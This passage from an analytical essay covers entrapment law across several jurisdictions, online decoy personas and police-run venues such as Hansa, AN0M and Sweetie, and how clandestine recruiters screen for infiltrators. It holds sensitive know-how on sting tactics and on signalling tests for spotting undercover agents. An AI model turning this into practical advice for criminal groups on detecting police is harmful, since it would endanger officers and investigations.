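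The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar position through the right to a fair trial. In *Teixeira de Castro v Portugal*, two officers had bought drugs from a man the authorities had no good reason to suspect, and no judge had supervised the operation. He had no more drugs on him than they had asked for. The court found that the officers had incited the offence instead of investigating in an "essentially passive" way. It later ruled for a Lithuanian prosecutor who had at first refused a bribe but accepted it after repeated offers.

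In Canada, under *R. v. Mack* (1988), police entrap someone if they offer a chance to commit a crime without reasonable suspicion of that person or a genuine inquiry into a suspected place. Even with such grounds, they entrap someone if they go beyond an offer and induce the crime. Reasonable suspicion requires only a possibility, supported by objective facts, that crime is occurring.

| Court | Main question | Who decides | Who bears the burden | Result |
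|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. federal courts | Was the defendant ready before first contact? | Usually a jury | The prosecution, once the defence shows inducement | Acquittal |
| Canada | Did police lack suspicion, or go beyond an offer? | Judge, after a guilty verdict | The accused | Stay |
| England and Wales | Did police go beyond an unexceptional opportunity? | Judge | The accused | Usually a stay |
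| European Court of Human Rights | Did police incite a crime that would not otherwise have happened? | National courts, with review at Strasbourg | The prosecution, unless the claim is wholly improbable | Finding of an unfair trial |

### Suspicion of an online space

When police place a persona in a chat room, they test everyone who answers it, including people they have never heard of. Canadian law allows this if the police reasonably suspect crime in a precisely defined place. The model for this rule was a six-block stretch of Vancouver where officers could ask anyone for drugs because dealing was common there.

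The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Ahmad* (2020) applied the idea to telephone numbers. Police had unverified tips that two numbers belonged to drug-delivery lines. Officers called them, asked for drugs and arranged to meet the men who answered. By five votes to four on the disputed appeal, the court held that police must corroborate a bare tip before offering the target a chance to commit a crime. They may do so during the call, for instance from how the other person responds to drug slang. An offer begins when the target could commit the crime just by answering "yes". The officer who called Javid Ahmad had enough evidence by that point, but the one who called Landon Williams did not, and only Williams got a stay. Justice Michael Moldaver disagreed about Williams and, according to the court's *Case in Brief* (2020), wanted rules that would catch only abusive police conduct.

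A sting on a website can reach thousands of people, while a phone number reaches only one at a time. The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Ramelson* (2022) concerned Project Raphael, in which police near Toronto posted escort advertisements on the classified site Backpage. The advertisements gave an age of 18, the lowest the site allowed, but hinted at someone younger. After a man agreed by text message to pay for sex, the officer said that the escort was a child. Over 20 days of operation, police arrested the 104 men who still came to the hotel room.

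The inspector who designed the project divided the men who replied into three groups: those who wanted only adults, those who were looking for a child, and those who were not looking for a child but would accept one. He meant to catch the last two groups. Most of the men apparently broke off contact once they learned the persona's age, but the police kept no count.

The court upheld the operation. It defined the "space" as the type of advertisement in the local escort section that stressed extreme youth, rather than the whole site. Earlier investigations had given police grounds to suspect that buyers were seeking children through such advertisements. The judges also weighed the seriousness of the crime, the number of people affected, their privacy and freedom of expression, and whether less intrusive methods would work. They accepted that the project had probably affected many men who would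 not have offended on their own. They allowed it partly because Parliament had made it a crime to agree to the meeting after learning the age, whatever the man was looking for at first.

Ramelson's lawyers objected that this reasoning would make almost any website count as narrow. This is a real danger, because police who write their own advertisements can usually describe a small category that those advertisements fit. To guard against it, the court requires that suspicion come from what other users were already posting. The court also warned that whole websites will seldom qualify, although some dark-web drug markets might, and suggested that police consider keeping data on the people they reach. Without such data, the accused has to prove that an operation was too broad when nobody knows how many people it tested.

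For operations against recruiters, the court's rule about offers favours decoy recruits. The police need grounds for having a decoy recruiter ask a stranger to join a plot, because that is an offer. A decoy recruit who posts only that he needs work isn't making an offer, because a recruiter can't commit a crime just by saying yes to that. If the recruiter replies by proposing to burn a van, the criminal idea is the recruiter's own. The police lose this protection if the persona starts asking for illegal work.

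English judges require less explanation of how a target came into contact with the persona. *R v Syed* (2018), a Court of Appeal case, concerned Haroon Syed, who wrote to "Abu Yusuf" on a messaging app in April 2016. Officers of MI5, the domestic security service, ran the Abu Yusuf identity. Syed mentioned an attack and asked whether Abu Yusuf could get "the gear". Over the next five months he asked for a machine gun, a suicide vest and then a bomb. He applied for a loan to pay for the bomb and handed over £150.

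Syed's lawyers said that other people online had groomed him and put him in touch with the persona, Abu Yusuf. The prosecution's evidence started with Syed's first message to Abu Yusuf and left out how the two had come into contact. The Court of Appeal did not consider this a problem. It treated a website or chatline as a place that police may investigate, found that suspicion arose when Syed wrote, and noted that he could have given evidence about earlier events. The recorded messages support its view that he drove the plot, since he repeatedly chased the officers. But if the first message is enough to justify suspicion, a court may never learn who encouraged the target to send it. English defendants then depend on the prosecution's duty to disclose material that would help them.

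### A Canadian stay and mixed American verdicts

The case of John Nuttall and Amanda Korody, a couple from British Columbia, shows how police can have good grounds to begin a sting and then go too far. According to the B.C. Supreme Court's *R. v. Nuttall* (2014), the undercover operation started after Canada's intelligence service reported Nuttall's interest in jihad. On 23 February 2013, an officer in traditional Muslim dress let Nuttall see him at a petrol station, and they met again a week later. By July, the couple had planted what they believed were bombs for Canada Day. Holzman (2016) recounts that police first presented them as self-radicalised converts and said the threat had been real.

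A jury convicted both in June 2015. Thirteen months later the trial judge, Catherine Bruce, stayed the case. Nuttall had said on tape that he wanted to kill and maim countless people, but Bruce found that the couple could not have designed or carried out a bombing without the police, whom she called "the leaders of the plot", Blue Line reported. The operation involved more than 240 officers and $900,000 in overtime, according to Burnaby Now. The defence also argued that officers had given Nuttall religious advice that deflected his doubts about terrorism, and that the couple feared the supposed terrorists would kill them if they withdrew, the journalist Amy Smart reported.

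The appeal court upheld the stay in December 2018. It agreed that the police had reasonable suspicion, but found that they "pushed and pushed and pushed" the couple towards a workable plan, as quoted in Pender Litigation's *Undercover Operation Was “A Travesty of Justice”*. An American prosecutor could have played the jury Nuttall's talk of killing as proof that he was predisposed. In Canada, such talk could justify starting an operation, but it could not excuse what officers did afterwards. The authorities could still try to protect the public through a peace bond, an order that can restrict people who pose a risk without convicting them. CFJC Today's *B.C. Appeal Court upholds stay in terror case over alleged bomb plot* reported that a court would next consider one for the couple.

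The prosecutions over the plot to kidnap Gretchen Whitmer, the governor of Michigan, produced no such clear ruling. FBI informants and undercover agents had joined the armed group involved, and the men who went to trial in federal court argued entrapment. In April 2022 a jury acquitted Daniel Harris and Brandon Caserta but could not agree on Adam Fox and Barry Croft, whom prosecutors called the leaders. A second jury convicted Fox and Croft that August. In separate state trials over support for the plot, juries convicted three men in 2022 and acquitted three others in 2023.

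American juries don't give reasons for their verdicts, so the acquittals of Harris and Caserta don't establish entrapment. The jury could also have doubted that the two men ever joined a conspiracy. Police can therefore learn much less about where the limit lies from the Whitmer verdicts than from Bruce's ruling. She had to explain what the police did wrong, and other forces could read her account before planning their own operations.

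### Why the defence usually fails in American terrorism cases

In *Accounting for the (Almost Complete) Failure of the Entrapment Defense* (2019), Norris used court decisions, a terrorism database and 37 interviews to study why the defence almost always fails. He found that many defendants plead guilty or choose another defence, so no jury considers their entrapment claim, and that informants and police can manipulate evidence. He also blames misconduct by prosecutors, irregular procedure and weaknesses in the legal tests.

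Aziz's count suggests that defendants raised entrapment in only about one in eight sting cases against Muslims. Defendants who face decades in prison have good reason to accept a plea deal even when they have a plausible entrapment claim, so we can't conclude from a low success rate at trial that most claims were weak.

Defendants who do go to trial can deny the crime and argue entrapment in the alternative, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Recent Entrapment Cases* explains, but a jury may find it odd to hear both that a man never joined a plot and that the government made him join it. Jurors may also have watched him place a bomb on video. Those who think he is guilty but was badly treated have no verdict that reflects both views, because, as Laguardia points out, they can only acquit or convict. Laguardia adds that judges don't ask jurors to consider whether he could have mounted an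 attack without help.

Entrapment claims can still help defendants who don't win outright. *How Entrapment Still Matters* (Norris, 2020) found that they had contributed to full or partial acquittals, hung juries and unexpectedly light sentences. In some cases, prosecutors dropped charges and let convicted defendants go free because they feared the defence would succeed at a retrial. These outcomes depend on the discretion of prosecutors, judges and individual jurors, but they qualify the common claim that the defence has never worked in a terrorism case.

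### What is wrong with creating a crime to punish it

The case against entrapment has to explain why someone who knowingly planted what he thought was a bomb should escape punishment. The judgments suggest an argument with four steps:

1. The state's right to punish rests on its duty to protect people from crime.
2. When its agents cause a crime that would not otherwise have happened, they protect nobody.
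3. If they cause the crime in order to punish it, the punishment lacks the purpose that gave the state its right to punish.
4. A court should therefore refuse to punish, even though the defendant is guilty.

Much depends on what "would not otherwise have happened" means. An officer who buys heroin causes that particular sale, but the dealer would have sold the bag to someone else. In *Looseley*, Lord Hutton asked whether the defendant would have behaved the same way if someone other than an officer had made the offer. That question is sensible for a dealer, who gets such offers every day, but it helps less with Cromitie, who was unlikely to be offered $250,000 by anyone else. He was dangerous only if he was willing and also had some chance of getting a real offer. The strongest claims of entrapment come from people who would accept an offer that only the government would make.

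Laguardia argues that such punishment lacks a purpose, because there is little need to lock up a man who was never a threat, and the state can hardly deter crime while enticing people into it. A supporter of stings could reply that punishing Cromitie still deters people who might meet a real recruiter. That may be true, but the same reasoning would also justify testing people at random and punishing those who fail, which few supporters of stings want.

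#### Testing virtue and detecting vice

Canadian judges condemn "random virtue-testing", which means offering people a chance to commit a crime merely to find out whether they will take it. An officer may use exactly the same words in a virtue test as in an ordinary drug purchase. The difference is the evidence he had beforehand. This may seem an odd distinction, since the person who accepts makes the same choice either way.

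Prior evidence matters partly because it raises the base rate of active offenders among the people police target, so a sting can mostly catch existing offenders instead of creating new ones. Suppose police make an offer to 1,000 people, and that active offenders always accept it while 3 percent of everyone else gives in. If ten of the 1,000 are active offenders, about 40 people will accept, and about 30 of them were doing nothing wrong before. If police first use evidence to find a group in which 200 of the 1,000 are active offenders, 224 people will accept, and only 24 of them will be new to crime.

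The people who refuse the offer also matter, because the state has deceived them and perhaps read their intimate messages even though they committed no crime. Courts seldom consider them because only those who accepted are put on trial.

#### The willing offender's complaint

O'Connor's dissent contains the best reply to this. Nobody threatened Jacobson or exploited his friendship, and he could have thrown the letters away. If he freely chose to break the law, he seems to have no more grounds for complaint than if a real seller had sold him the same pictures. The law does not excuse someone because a friend tempted him, so he should be no less to blame when the tempter works for the government.

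English law accepts nearly all of this. Stark notes in *Non-State Entrapment* that it regards entrapped defendants as fully responsible. Lord Nicholls answered that a court stays the case because the police behaved improperly, and that the defendant may or may not be less to blame. On this view, the objection is the public's, because its courts should not help officials punish a crime that those officials arranged. The objection does not apply to a friend who tempts a man into a robbery, because the friend does not then claim the authority to try him.

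This answer explains why the state should not prosecute, but it makes the defendant's freedom look like a windfall. Although a court could punish the officers and still convict him, officers seldom face punishment for operations their superiors approved, whereas a stay deprives the whole force of the conviction it wanted. A willing offender may also have a complaint of his own. If police tempt only members of one religion, he can fairly ask why they never tested equally willing people outside it.

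English judges try to balance the integrity of the courts against the need to punish serious crime, and in *Syed* they cited the seriousness of terrorism as a reason to allow the operation. Seriousness is a good reason to investigate energetically but a weaker reason to tolerate inducement, because a person whom the state draws into a serious crime faces the longest sentence.

### Proposals for reform

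One proposal would have American courts judge police conduct directly. According to notes that Chan Robles reproduces, the Model Penal Code, an influential draft for American legislatures, would allow the entrapment defence whatever the defendant's predisposition, if officials created a substantial risk that the person they tempted would offend. Several Supreme Court justices have favoured similar tests since 1932, but never a majority. Such a test would have helped Cromitie, though it might also free a committed terrorist because an informant had offered him too much.

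Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk's proposal to require reasonable suspicion before inducement would bring U.S. law closer to Canada's. It would be a smaller change to American practice than it sounds. Under the FBI's 1980 undercover guidelines, which the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in *Jacobson*, agents could offer an inducement only if there was a reasonable indication that the target was involved in similar crime or likely to be, or if the opportunity was designed to draw people who were already predisposed. The second condition is close to the Canadian rule about suspected places, but a defendant gains little from an internal guideline unless a court will enforce it.

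Laguardia doubts that juries will ever acquit many entrapped terrorism defendants and proposes that judges sharply reduce their sentences instead, below the statutory minimum if necessary. Judges would consider how much of a threat the defendant posed without the government's help. The proposal suits cases in which a jury is unwilling to acquit a man who planted a bomb, but the police would still get a conviction and so keep most of their incentive to run more stings. Judges would also need the power to sentence below the statutory minimum, which the Newburgh judge lacked in 2011.

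## Personas and police-run sites that catch recruiters and organisers

It is usually clearer who proposed the crime when the decoy is a recruit or a venue than when it is a recruiter. But decoy recruits and venues may catch only people whom a network can replace within days, and miss the organisers. An organiser here is someone whose arrest would stop or noticeably slow the crimes, such as the person who pays for attacks or runs a market.

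A recruiter isn't necessarily an organiser. A British court convicted Johannes Natland, a Norwegian teenager, of plotting a murder in West Yorkshire for a gang called the Foxtrot Network. According to NDTV's *How Agent 47 Turned European Teenagers Into Real-Life Assassins*, the person who recruited him online as "Generalen" was 16 and had been living in a children's home. Police believe someone else, "Agent 47", booked Natland's flight, and a third person, known only as "1", sent maps and videos showing where guns were hidden. A police decoy in Natland's place would have met Generalen first, and arresting him at that point would have caught a 16-year-old recruiter but not Agent 47 or "1".

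### The computer-generated child

In 2013 the Dutch branch of Terre des Hommes, a children's charity, used Sweetie, a computer-generated ten-year-old Filipina, in chat rooms to find men who pay children to perform sex acts on webcam. Sweetie was a decoy victim rather than a recruit, but the method is similar because the operators waited for the men to make an offer. According to Terre des Hommes, the operators engaged once a man began talking in a sexually suggestive way, and they stored everything he wrote.

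About 20,000 men made contact in ten weeks, and 1,000 of them offered money, according to PBS's *Computer-generated child used to catch 1,000 online predators* (2013). The charity identified the 1,000 through social media and gave their names to police. Wallis and King's *Online sex tourism* (2013) reports that these men came from 71 countries. SunStar's *Anti-child porn avatar Sweetie levels up* later reported eight known convictions. That is less than 1 percent of the men the charity named, though other convictions may have gone unreported.

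Prosecutors needed more than a name and a chat log. The Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, explains that live webcam performances leave few traces that police can use, and that cases often cross borders, creating conflicts over jurisdiction. In some countries, it was also unclear whether a man commits an offence by making an offer to a child who doesn't exist.

The first Sweetie needed a person at the keyboard for every conversation, so the developers gave the charity's next version, Sweetie 2.0, a chatbot that could work around the clock in several chat rooms. This would produce more names, but the charity already had the names of far more people than the courts had convicted. Sweetie 2.0 makes more sense as a deterrent, which was one of its stated aims.

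Neither version of Sweetie was likely to reach organisers. The men who wrote to her were buyers, and the adults who supply real children to them had no reason to contact her. Catching buyers is worthwhile because they are also dangerous, but it does not stop the suppliers.

### Civilians and journalists among jihadists

Some people who have posed online as jihadists or sympathisers had no official role. After 11 September 2001, Shannen Rossmiller, a Montana resident, began looking for terrorists on the internet and passing what she found to federal agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Use of the Internet*, her information led to the arrests of a National Guardsman, who was convicted of attempted espionage in 2004, and a Pennsylvania man who prosecutors said wanted to blow up oil installations.

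Rossmiller posed as a militant recruiter in these cases, and she caught volunteers rather than recruiters. The Congressional Research Service notes that a private citizen can work outside the constraints that may bind federal employees. That freedom makes such people useful to the authorities, but it also means nobody has to authorise what they do. The agencies have never publicly discussed how they used the information.

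In 2014 a French journalist who writes as Anna Erelle posed on Facebook as a 20-year-old convert called Mélodie. After she shared a video of a French Islamic State fighter, he wrote to her from Syria. Over Skype he proposed marriage and urged her to join him. Erelle travelled as far as Amsterdam before breaking off contact. She had found an active recruiter, heard his promises and learned how he wanted her to travel. But French police could not arrest him in a war zone, and she has faced death threats since her story appeared.

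### Answering an advertisement for sabotage

In July 2024 reporters tried the same approach on people who hire saboteurs in Europe. OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024) describes how they invented Valeri Ivanov, a 26-year-old Russian-speaking Estonian who worked part-time as a land surveyor and wanted extra money. They gave him a family, hobbies, a profile on the Russian social network VKontakte and a fake scan of an identity document.

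Ivanov wrote to "Privet Bot" ("Hi Bot"), a Telegram account. Grey Zone, a channel associated with the Russian mercenary group Wagner, had advertised the account to its 550,000 subscribers. Despite the name, a person seems to have written most of the replies. The person asked who Ivanov was, whether he was acting alone, which weapons he had used in the army and whether he had ever killed anyone, then offered him a choice of jobs at $10,000 or more each, including burning a Ukrainian military vehicle and committing murder.

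Ivanov said he could manage the arson. The recruiter told him to make a Molotov cocktail, practise with it in a forest and send a video. When Ivanov asked for the address of a target, the recruiter told him to suggest one himself, and the reporters ended the conversation.

There is little doubt that the recruiter proposed the crimes, but the reporters never learned the recruiter's identity. They showed the transcript to officials from five security agencies, four of whom said it closely resembled Russian recruitment they had seen. A source at a German agency said such recruits often don't know whom they are working for, because long chains of middlemen separate them from whoever ordered the attack.

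Unlike Callum's recruiter, Privet Bot offered to pay only after a mission, in cryptocurrency. A police officer posing as Ivanov would probably also have had to stage a convincing fire to obtain even one payment, and tracing it might have led only to another middleman.

Losing a recruit does such a recruiter little harm. Indrek Kannik, who directs an Estonian security think tank, called the method "trash fishing" because few approaches succeed but each costs almost nothing. The reporters did cause some disruption. After they contacted Telegram, it blocked Grey Zone and several smaller channels for app users with phone numbers from several EU countries, though people could still read them in a browser.

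At the time, nobody had linked Privet Bot to a particular attack. British prosecutors later said that Dylan Earl, who organised an arson attack on a warehouse in east London in March 2024, had been in contact with the account. Earl and the men he hired went to prison, but the person behind the account did not.

Police have announced many arrests for online recruitment to violence but have said little about posing as potential recruits. MCAC's *Europol task force nets 280 arrests* reports that a European task force on violence for hire made 280 arrests in its first year. That total doesn't show how many of those arrested gave orders. The Australian Federal Police and their Danish and Swedish counterparts arrested a young man in Australia whom they suspect of trying to recruit contract killers for gang conflicts in the Nordic countries. A Danish police official credited the arrest to close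 cooperation between the three countries. Security services in Ukraine and Israel have also announced arrests linked to online recruitment by Russian or Iranian handlers, mostly of the people hired rather than the handlers. Any of these forces may have used decoy recruits and kept quiet to protect the method, but there is too little public evidence to count the organisers caught that way.

### The North Korean recruiter on a borrowed laptop

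Two security researchers, Mauro Eldritch and Heiner García, got much closer to a recruiter in an operation they made public in 2025. North Korean workers take remote technology jobs at Western companies under other people's names, and their wages help fund a government under sanctions. They need people to lend an identity, attend interviews and keep a laptop running in the United States. In *Smile, You’re on Camera*, the two researchers describe how García posed as such a person and Eldritch prepared the laptop.

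Recruiters had posted the same offer to dozens of developers on GitHub, a site for sharing computer code. García guessed that they kept poor records of whom they had contacted, so he copied the profile of one of the developers, Andy Jones, and booked a meeting. A recruiter who called himself Aaron accepted him as Jones and, because García acted naive, explained the scheme in detail. Jones would get 20 percent of the salary if he attended the interviews, or 10 percent if he only lent his identity and laptop. Aaron wanted his Social Security number, access to his bank accounts and use of the laptop at all hours.

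The laptop Aaron connected to was actually a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that the security company ANY.RUN normally provides for studying malicious software. The company added programming tools and a realistic history of use, and the researchers routed its traffic through a home internet connection in the United States. They could watch every click, cut off the internet or crash the machine. After each crash, they persuaded Aaron that the system needed restoring. Each restoration erased his work, which kept him busy for weeks without letting him harm anyone.

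Aaron revealed the most when he used the machine as if it were his own. He signed in to his Google account, and his browser loaded his usual tools, including AI programs that fill in job applications and suggest answers during interviews. The researchers then crashed the connection while his email was open and read his inbox.

García also invented a rival recruiter, Ralph, who had supposedly offered Jones a better deal. Aaron asked Jones to ignore Ralph and said that a member of his team would help. A second operator, "Assassin", used the laptop from the same internet address as Aaron, so the researchers concluded that the two shared equipment. They also thought that different North Korean teams probably communicated badly, since Aaron found it plausible that another recruiter would poach his candidate.

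The researchers ended the operation by letting the laptop's location appear as Germany. Aaron checked the hardware and the internet address, realised what had happened and confronted García on Telegram. The Hacker News (2025) reported that researchers had never before watched these operators work live. The researchers recorded a recruiter's face, tools and habits, but reported no arrests and did not identify whoever gave him orders.

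Copying a real developer was a questionable choice, because Aaron meant to apply for jobs under that developer's name. Spokoyny and colleagues took care not to copy a real person. In *Hiring Lazarus APT's IT Workers in a Fake DeFi Startup*, Eldritch and García later reversed the roles by setting up a fake cryptocurrency company and hiring suspected North Korean workers, which let them watch what such workers do after they get the job.

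### A drug market under police management

The best-documented decoy venue is Hansa, a dark-web market that sold mostly drugs. After its administrators were arrested in Germany, Dutch police moved the site from servers in Lithuania to their own and ran it from 20 June to 20 July 2017. A Dutch judicial authority had approved the takeover, according to *AlphaBay and Hansa taken down in coordinated operations* (2017). Officers used the administrators' accounts, so users saw no change of management. They also secretly changed the site's code to collect more identifying information.

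During that month an American-led operation closed AlphaBay, a larger market, and its users looked for somewhere else to trade. Many went to Hansa, the obvious alternative, which police were secretly running to identify its users. Europol's director, Rob Wainwright, said at a press conference that the number of Hansa users rose eightfold (Krebs on Security, 2017).

DutchNews.nl (2017) reported that police monitored more than 50,000 transactions and passed about 10,000 foreign buyers' addresses to Europol. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA, 2018) said officers later used the data to visit suspected opioid buyers at home in the United States and the Netherlands. It said police had also identified sellers, moderators and administrators, but did not say how many of each.

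The information led police to some suppliers. *Dutch police break up major dark web drugs gang, four arrested* (DutchNews.nl, 2018) describes a follow-up to Hansa in which Dutch police arrested four people in March 2018, accusing them of selling large volumes of drugs around the world. Three were processing orders online when officers arrived, and the fourth was using 3D printers to make what police called packaging materials. Catching a gang of that size matters more than catching a buyer with a few grams. But other sellers moved to another site, Dream Market, and 20 percent of them changed their shop's name, according to NL Times.

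Police had found Hansa's administrators, the people most clearly in charge of it, before taking over the site. Running the market gave police new evidence mainly about its users.

### Encrypted phones and false attack services

The FBI's AN0M phones reached people higher up in criminal organisations because organisers used the phones to run their businesses. In 2018 the FBI closed Phantom Secure, a company that sold encrypted phones to criminals, and an informant then offered the Bureau a successor he was developing. Distributors whom criminals already trusted sold the phones, and the system secretly sent investigators a copy of each message.

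By the time the operation ended in June 2021, it had involved about 12,000 phones in more than 100 countries, and investigators had collected about 27 million messages. Police had arrested more than 800 people. American prosecutors charged 17 people with administering or distributing the phones, which the defendants had believed belonged to a genuine criminal company.

Users thought the phones were secure, so they openly discussed shipments, prices and killings. Police could read both a manager's orders and the replies from the people who carried them out. They could not always arrest the managers they identified. Hakan Ayik, an Australian fugitive whom police credited with spreading the phones among criminals, remained free until Turkish police arrested him in November 2023.

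Defendants challenged the evidence mainly by arguing that police had no right to collect their messages. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in January 2025 that courts could use the messages as evidence in cases of serious crime, even though the FBI had not told German authorities which European country had helped collect them. Australian defendants argued that police had intercepted their communications unlawfully. Parliament passed a law in 2025 confirming that the interception was lawful, and the High Court upheld the law that October.

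These disputes were about surveillance rather than entrapment. The FBI gave drug traffickers a way to communicate, but it didn't offer them drugs or suggest crimes. A police-run venue can therefore avoid much of the objection to the Newburgh sting, although it may expose the private messages of people the police had no reason to suspect.

In March 2023 Britain's National Crime Agency disclosed that it had created several fake websites offering distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working. Several thousand people had accessed the sites. Those who registered got no attack tools, and the agency kept their details. It planned to warn users in Britain and pass information about others to foreign police. The sites could attract customers but hardly any organisers, because someone who already ran such a service had little reason to sign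 up for another. The agency mainly wanted to deter customers, so this mattered less than it would have for an operation seeking recruiters.

### When to close a venue

Police could run the fake DDoS sites without helping anyone commit an attack. But offenders must be able to use a market or forum, or they will leave. Each extra week it runs gives police more information but also gives offenders more time to commit crimes.

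American agencies argued over this trade-off in 2008. The CIA and Saudi Arabia had reportedly created a jihadist website to attract and monitor militants. According to the Congressional Research Service, analysts used it to follow attack plans, and the information led to arrests before the attackers could act. But militants entering Iraq were also reportedly using the site to share plans for attacks on American troops. Officials decided that the danger to the troops outweighed the value of the intelligence, and a military computer team shut the site down.

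The shutdown accidentally disrupted servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas. Joseph Wippl, who had spent 30 years as a CIA operations officer, said in Boston University's *U.S. cyberattacks CIA Web site* that the Americans could have handled it more tactfully by informing the Saudis. He was not surprised that the military had put American lives ahead of a clandestine operation.

The CIA gained intelligence every week the forum stayed open, while soldiers in Iraq bore much of the risk. An agency that runs such a site is therefore a poor judge of when to close it. The soldiers' commanders are not neutral either, since they may see the attacks a forum helps to organise more clearly than the attacks its intelligence prevents. A fair decision needs someone who can compare the two, and a review date set before the operation starts.

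Even an experienced operator may not know how dangerous the users are. Jihadica's *Spy Forums* argued that the site was probably al-Hesbah, a forum that Saudi activists favoured. One reader noted that the writer Abu Dujana al-Khurasani had apparently started out there. In December 2009 he killed seven CIA officers and contractors in a suicide bombing in Afghanistan. If Jihadica and the reader were both right, the CIA had been watching a site where one of its future attackers started out. Closing it earlier might not have stopped him, because militants can move a forum to another server.

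Closing a venue also has a psychological effect. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, argues that intelligence operations against online jihadists share the aim of spreading mistrust.

The Dutch police faced a similar choice at Hansa. They gave postal services and couriers more than 500 Dutch addresses so that deliveries could be stopped, and foreign police may have intercepted other parcels. But the market handled more than 50,000 transactions during the month the police ran it, so many drugs probably reached their buyers. Buyers might have ordered the same drugs elsewhere, though AlphaBay's closure had just made that harder. The police gathered information about thousands of people that month, and a defender can reasonably say that this justified letting the sales go ahead. A second month would have been harder to justify, since the police had already identified many regular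 users and would have let thousands more sales go ahead.

### Reaching the people in charge

How high in a criminal network an operation reaches depends on what organisers have to do themselves. AN0M captured organisers' orders because they needed to communicate. The fake DDoS service and the Sweetie persona mostly identified customers, since organisers had no need to interact with either. Hansa reached an intermediate level because a substantial drug supplier had to use a market to sell to strangers.

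Decoy recruits have a harder task, since an organiser can hire someone else to deal with candidates. Erelle was unusual in speaking directly to a committed militant. Ivanov learned what attacks the recruiter wanted and what he would pay, but no more about his employer than a real recruit would have. If Ivanov had carried out a mission, his handlers might have trusted him with more, but police can hardly let a decoy commit arson to gain that trust.

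García and Eldritch partly got round this by bringing the recruiter into a place they controlled. The laptop was in effect a decoy venue built for one person, and Aaron exposed his colleagues and accounts while using it, not while interviewing Jones. Their method depended on the recruiter needing remote access to the recruit's computer. A recruiter who wants someone to burn a van doesn't need that access and can end all contact by deleting an account.

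A decoy venue is better than a decoy recruit for mapping an existing network, but worse for finding out whether anyone is recruiting and for what. Ivanov learned in a short conversation that a stranger was offering money for arson and murder. A police-run drug market might never have revealed that offer, however many users it had.

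## How clandestine recruiters screen for infiltrators

The recruiter behind Privet Bot could be careless with strangers because a mistake would probably mean losing little more than a Telegram account. A member of an armed group who recruits in person has much more reason to check who wants to join, because he risks prison whenever he approaches a stranger, and one informant among his recruits can expose everyone they work with.

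### Recruitment as a trust game

*The recruiter's dilemma* (Hegghammer, 2013) treats recruitment as a trust game, in which one player must decide whether to rely on another without knowing that person's intentions. The recruiter wants people who are willing to fight, loyal and vigilant. He can't observe these qualities, so he looks for signs that usually accompany them. Infiltrators know this and copy the signs by dressing, behaving and talking like supporters, so the recruiter must also judge how reliable the signs are.

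A recruiter's best evidence that a candidate is genuine is a sign that a genuine candidate can show and an impostor cannot. An expensive sign doesn't necessarily meet this test. Many sincere volunteers couldn't donate $10,000, but a police force with a budget for it easily could.

Hegghammer borrows the sociologist Diego Gambetta's division of signs into cues, marks and symbolic signs. A cue is a feature people are born with, such as the shape of a face. A mark is a by-product of how someone has lived, such as a scar. A symbolic sign is a conventional gesture, style of dress or statement. Cues and marks are usually harder to fake, so among jihadists a wound from Afghanistan would be more convincing than praise of Osama bin Laden. But an intelligence service can pass some checks based on cues by employing someone who already has the right features.

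Suppose 1,000 people offer to join a clandestine group and 100 of them are infiltrators. The recruiter thinks one infiltrator would do 50 times as much harm as a genuine recruit would do good, so he wants odds better than 50 to 1 that a candidate is genuine. The odds are only 9 to 1, so without a test he should turn everyone away.

He then finds a sign that 60 percent of genuine candidates can show but only 5 percent of infiltrators can. If he admits everyone who shows it, he gets 540 genuine recruits and five infiltrators, but turns away 360 genuine candidates. The test multiplies the odds that a recruit is genuine by 12, the ratio of the two pass rates, raising them to 108 to 1. A slogan that anyone can repeat would have left the odds at 9 to 1. If an infiltrator could do no more harm than a genuine recruit could do good, 9 to 1 would be enough and he could skip the test. Privet Bot is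 in roughly this position.

Hegghammer built on work by the political scientist Jeremy Weinstein, who studied how rebel groups keep out opportunists. Tests that discourage opportunists may not discourage spies, who have a salary and a mission. Hanson (2020), in *Good Times and Bad Apples*, uses evidence from rebel groups in Northeast India to argue that government crackdowns screen out low-quality recruits. Naga rebels who were treated more leniently gained members and money but became undisciplined and divided. Danger is therefore a useful test of commitment, but a weaker test for infiltrators, because undercover officers have agreed to face danger as part of the job.

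### How al-Qaida recruited in Saudi Arabia

Hegghammer applied the model to al-Qaida on the Arabian Peninsula, which operated in Saudi Arabia between 2002 and 2006. The group was far weaker than the state it was fighting, so its recruiters had good reason to fear infiltration. The group also published an unusual amount, including 52 magazine issues, 18 films and many biographies of dead members. Hegghammer used these and secondary sources, such as Saudi media interviews with captured members, to compile a list of 260 people. He had fuller information on a core sample of the 69 most active and best-known fighters.

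He divided the recruiters' work into outreach (finding willing people) and screening. Screening had three stages: a first evaluation, probing, and "costly induction", in which a recruit proves himself by doing something he would rather avoid.

#### Outreach

The group ran websites, and its magazines printed the editors' email addresses and invited readers to contribute. Yet Hegghammer found no account of anyone joining through the internet. The leaders apologised that they could not accept offers made online and encouraged the volunteers to form their own cells. One man became so frustrated looking for collaborators that he carried out an attack alone.

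Mosques were also difficult places to recruit. One of the group's ideologues reportedly toured small mosques in Riyadh in 2002, giving fiery speeches, but stricter policing made this impossible after October.

Recruiters mostly met candidates in private homes, either at lectures by radical preachers or at receptions where veterans of the wars in Afghanistan, Bosnia and Chechnya told stories. Police could not easily see inside, but a guest could bring a friend the host had never met. An impostor would be outnumbered by people who might hurt him if they caught him lying. Most people there did not belong to the group, and the authorities left the gatherings alone until the summer of 2003.

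#### First evaluation

Recruiters learned little from a candidate's tribe, because the same tribes were well represented in the security services. Nationality mattered much more. Only 12 of the 260 names belonged to Arabs from other countries and none to South Asians, although these two groups made up about a quarter of the country's residents. Hegghammer thinks recruiters found it easier to check a Saudi's background and saw poor migrants as open to bribery or blackmail, but he also blames prejudice.

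Recruiters required candidates to be pious, but so many Saudis were pious that this did little to set anyone apart. Radical talk was no more reliable, since several preachers who had expressed extreme anti-American views in 2001 and 2002 went quiet when the fighting started in Saudi Arabia in 2003.

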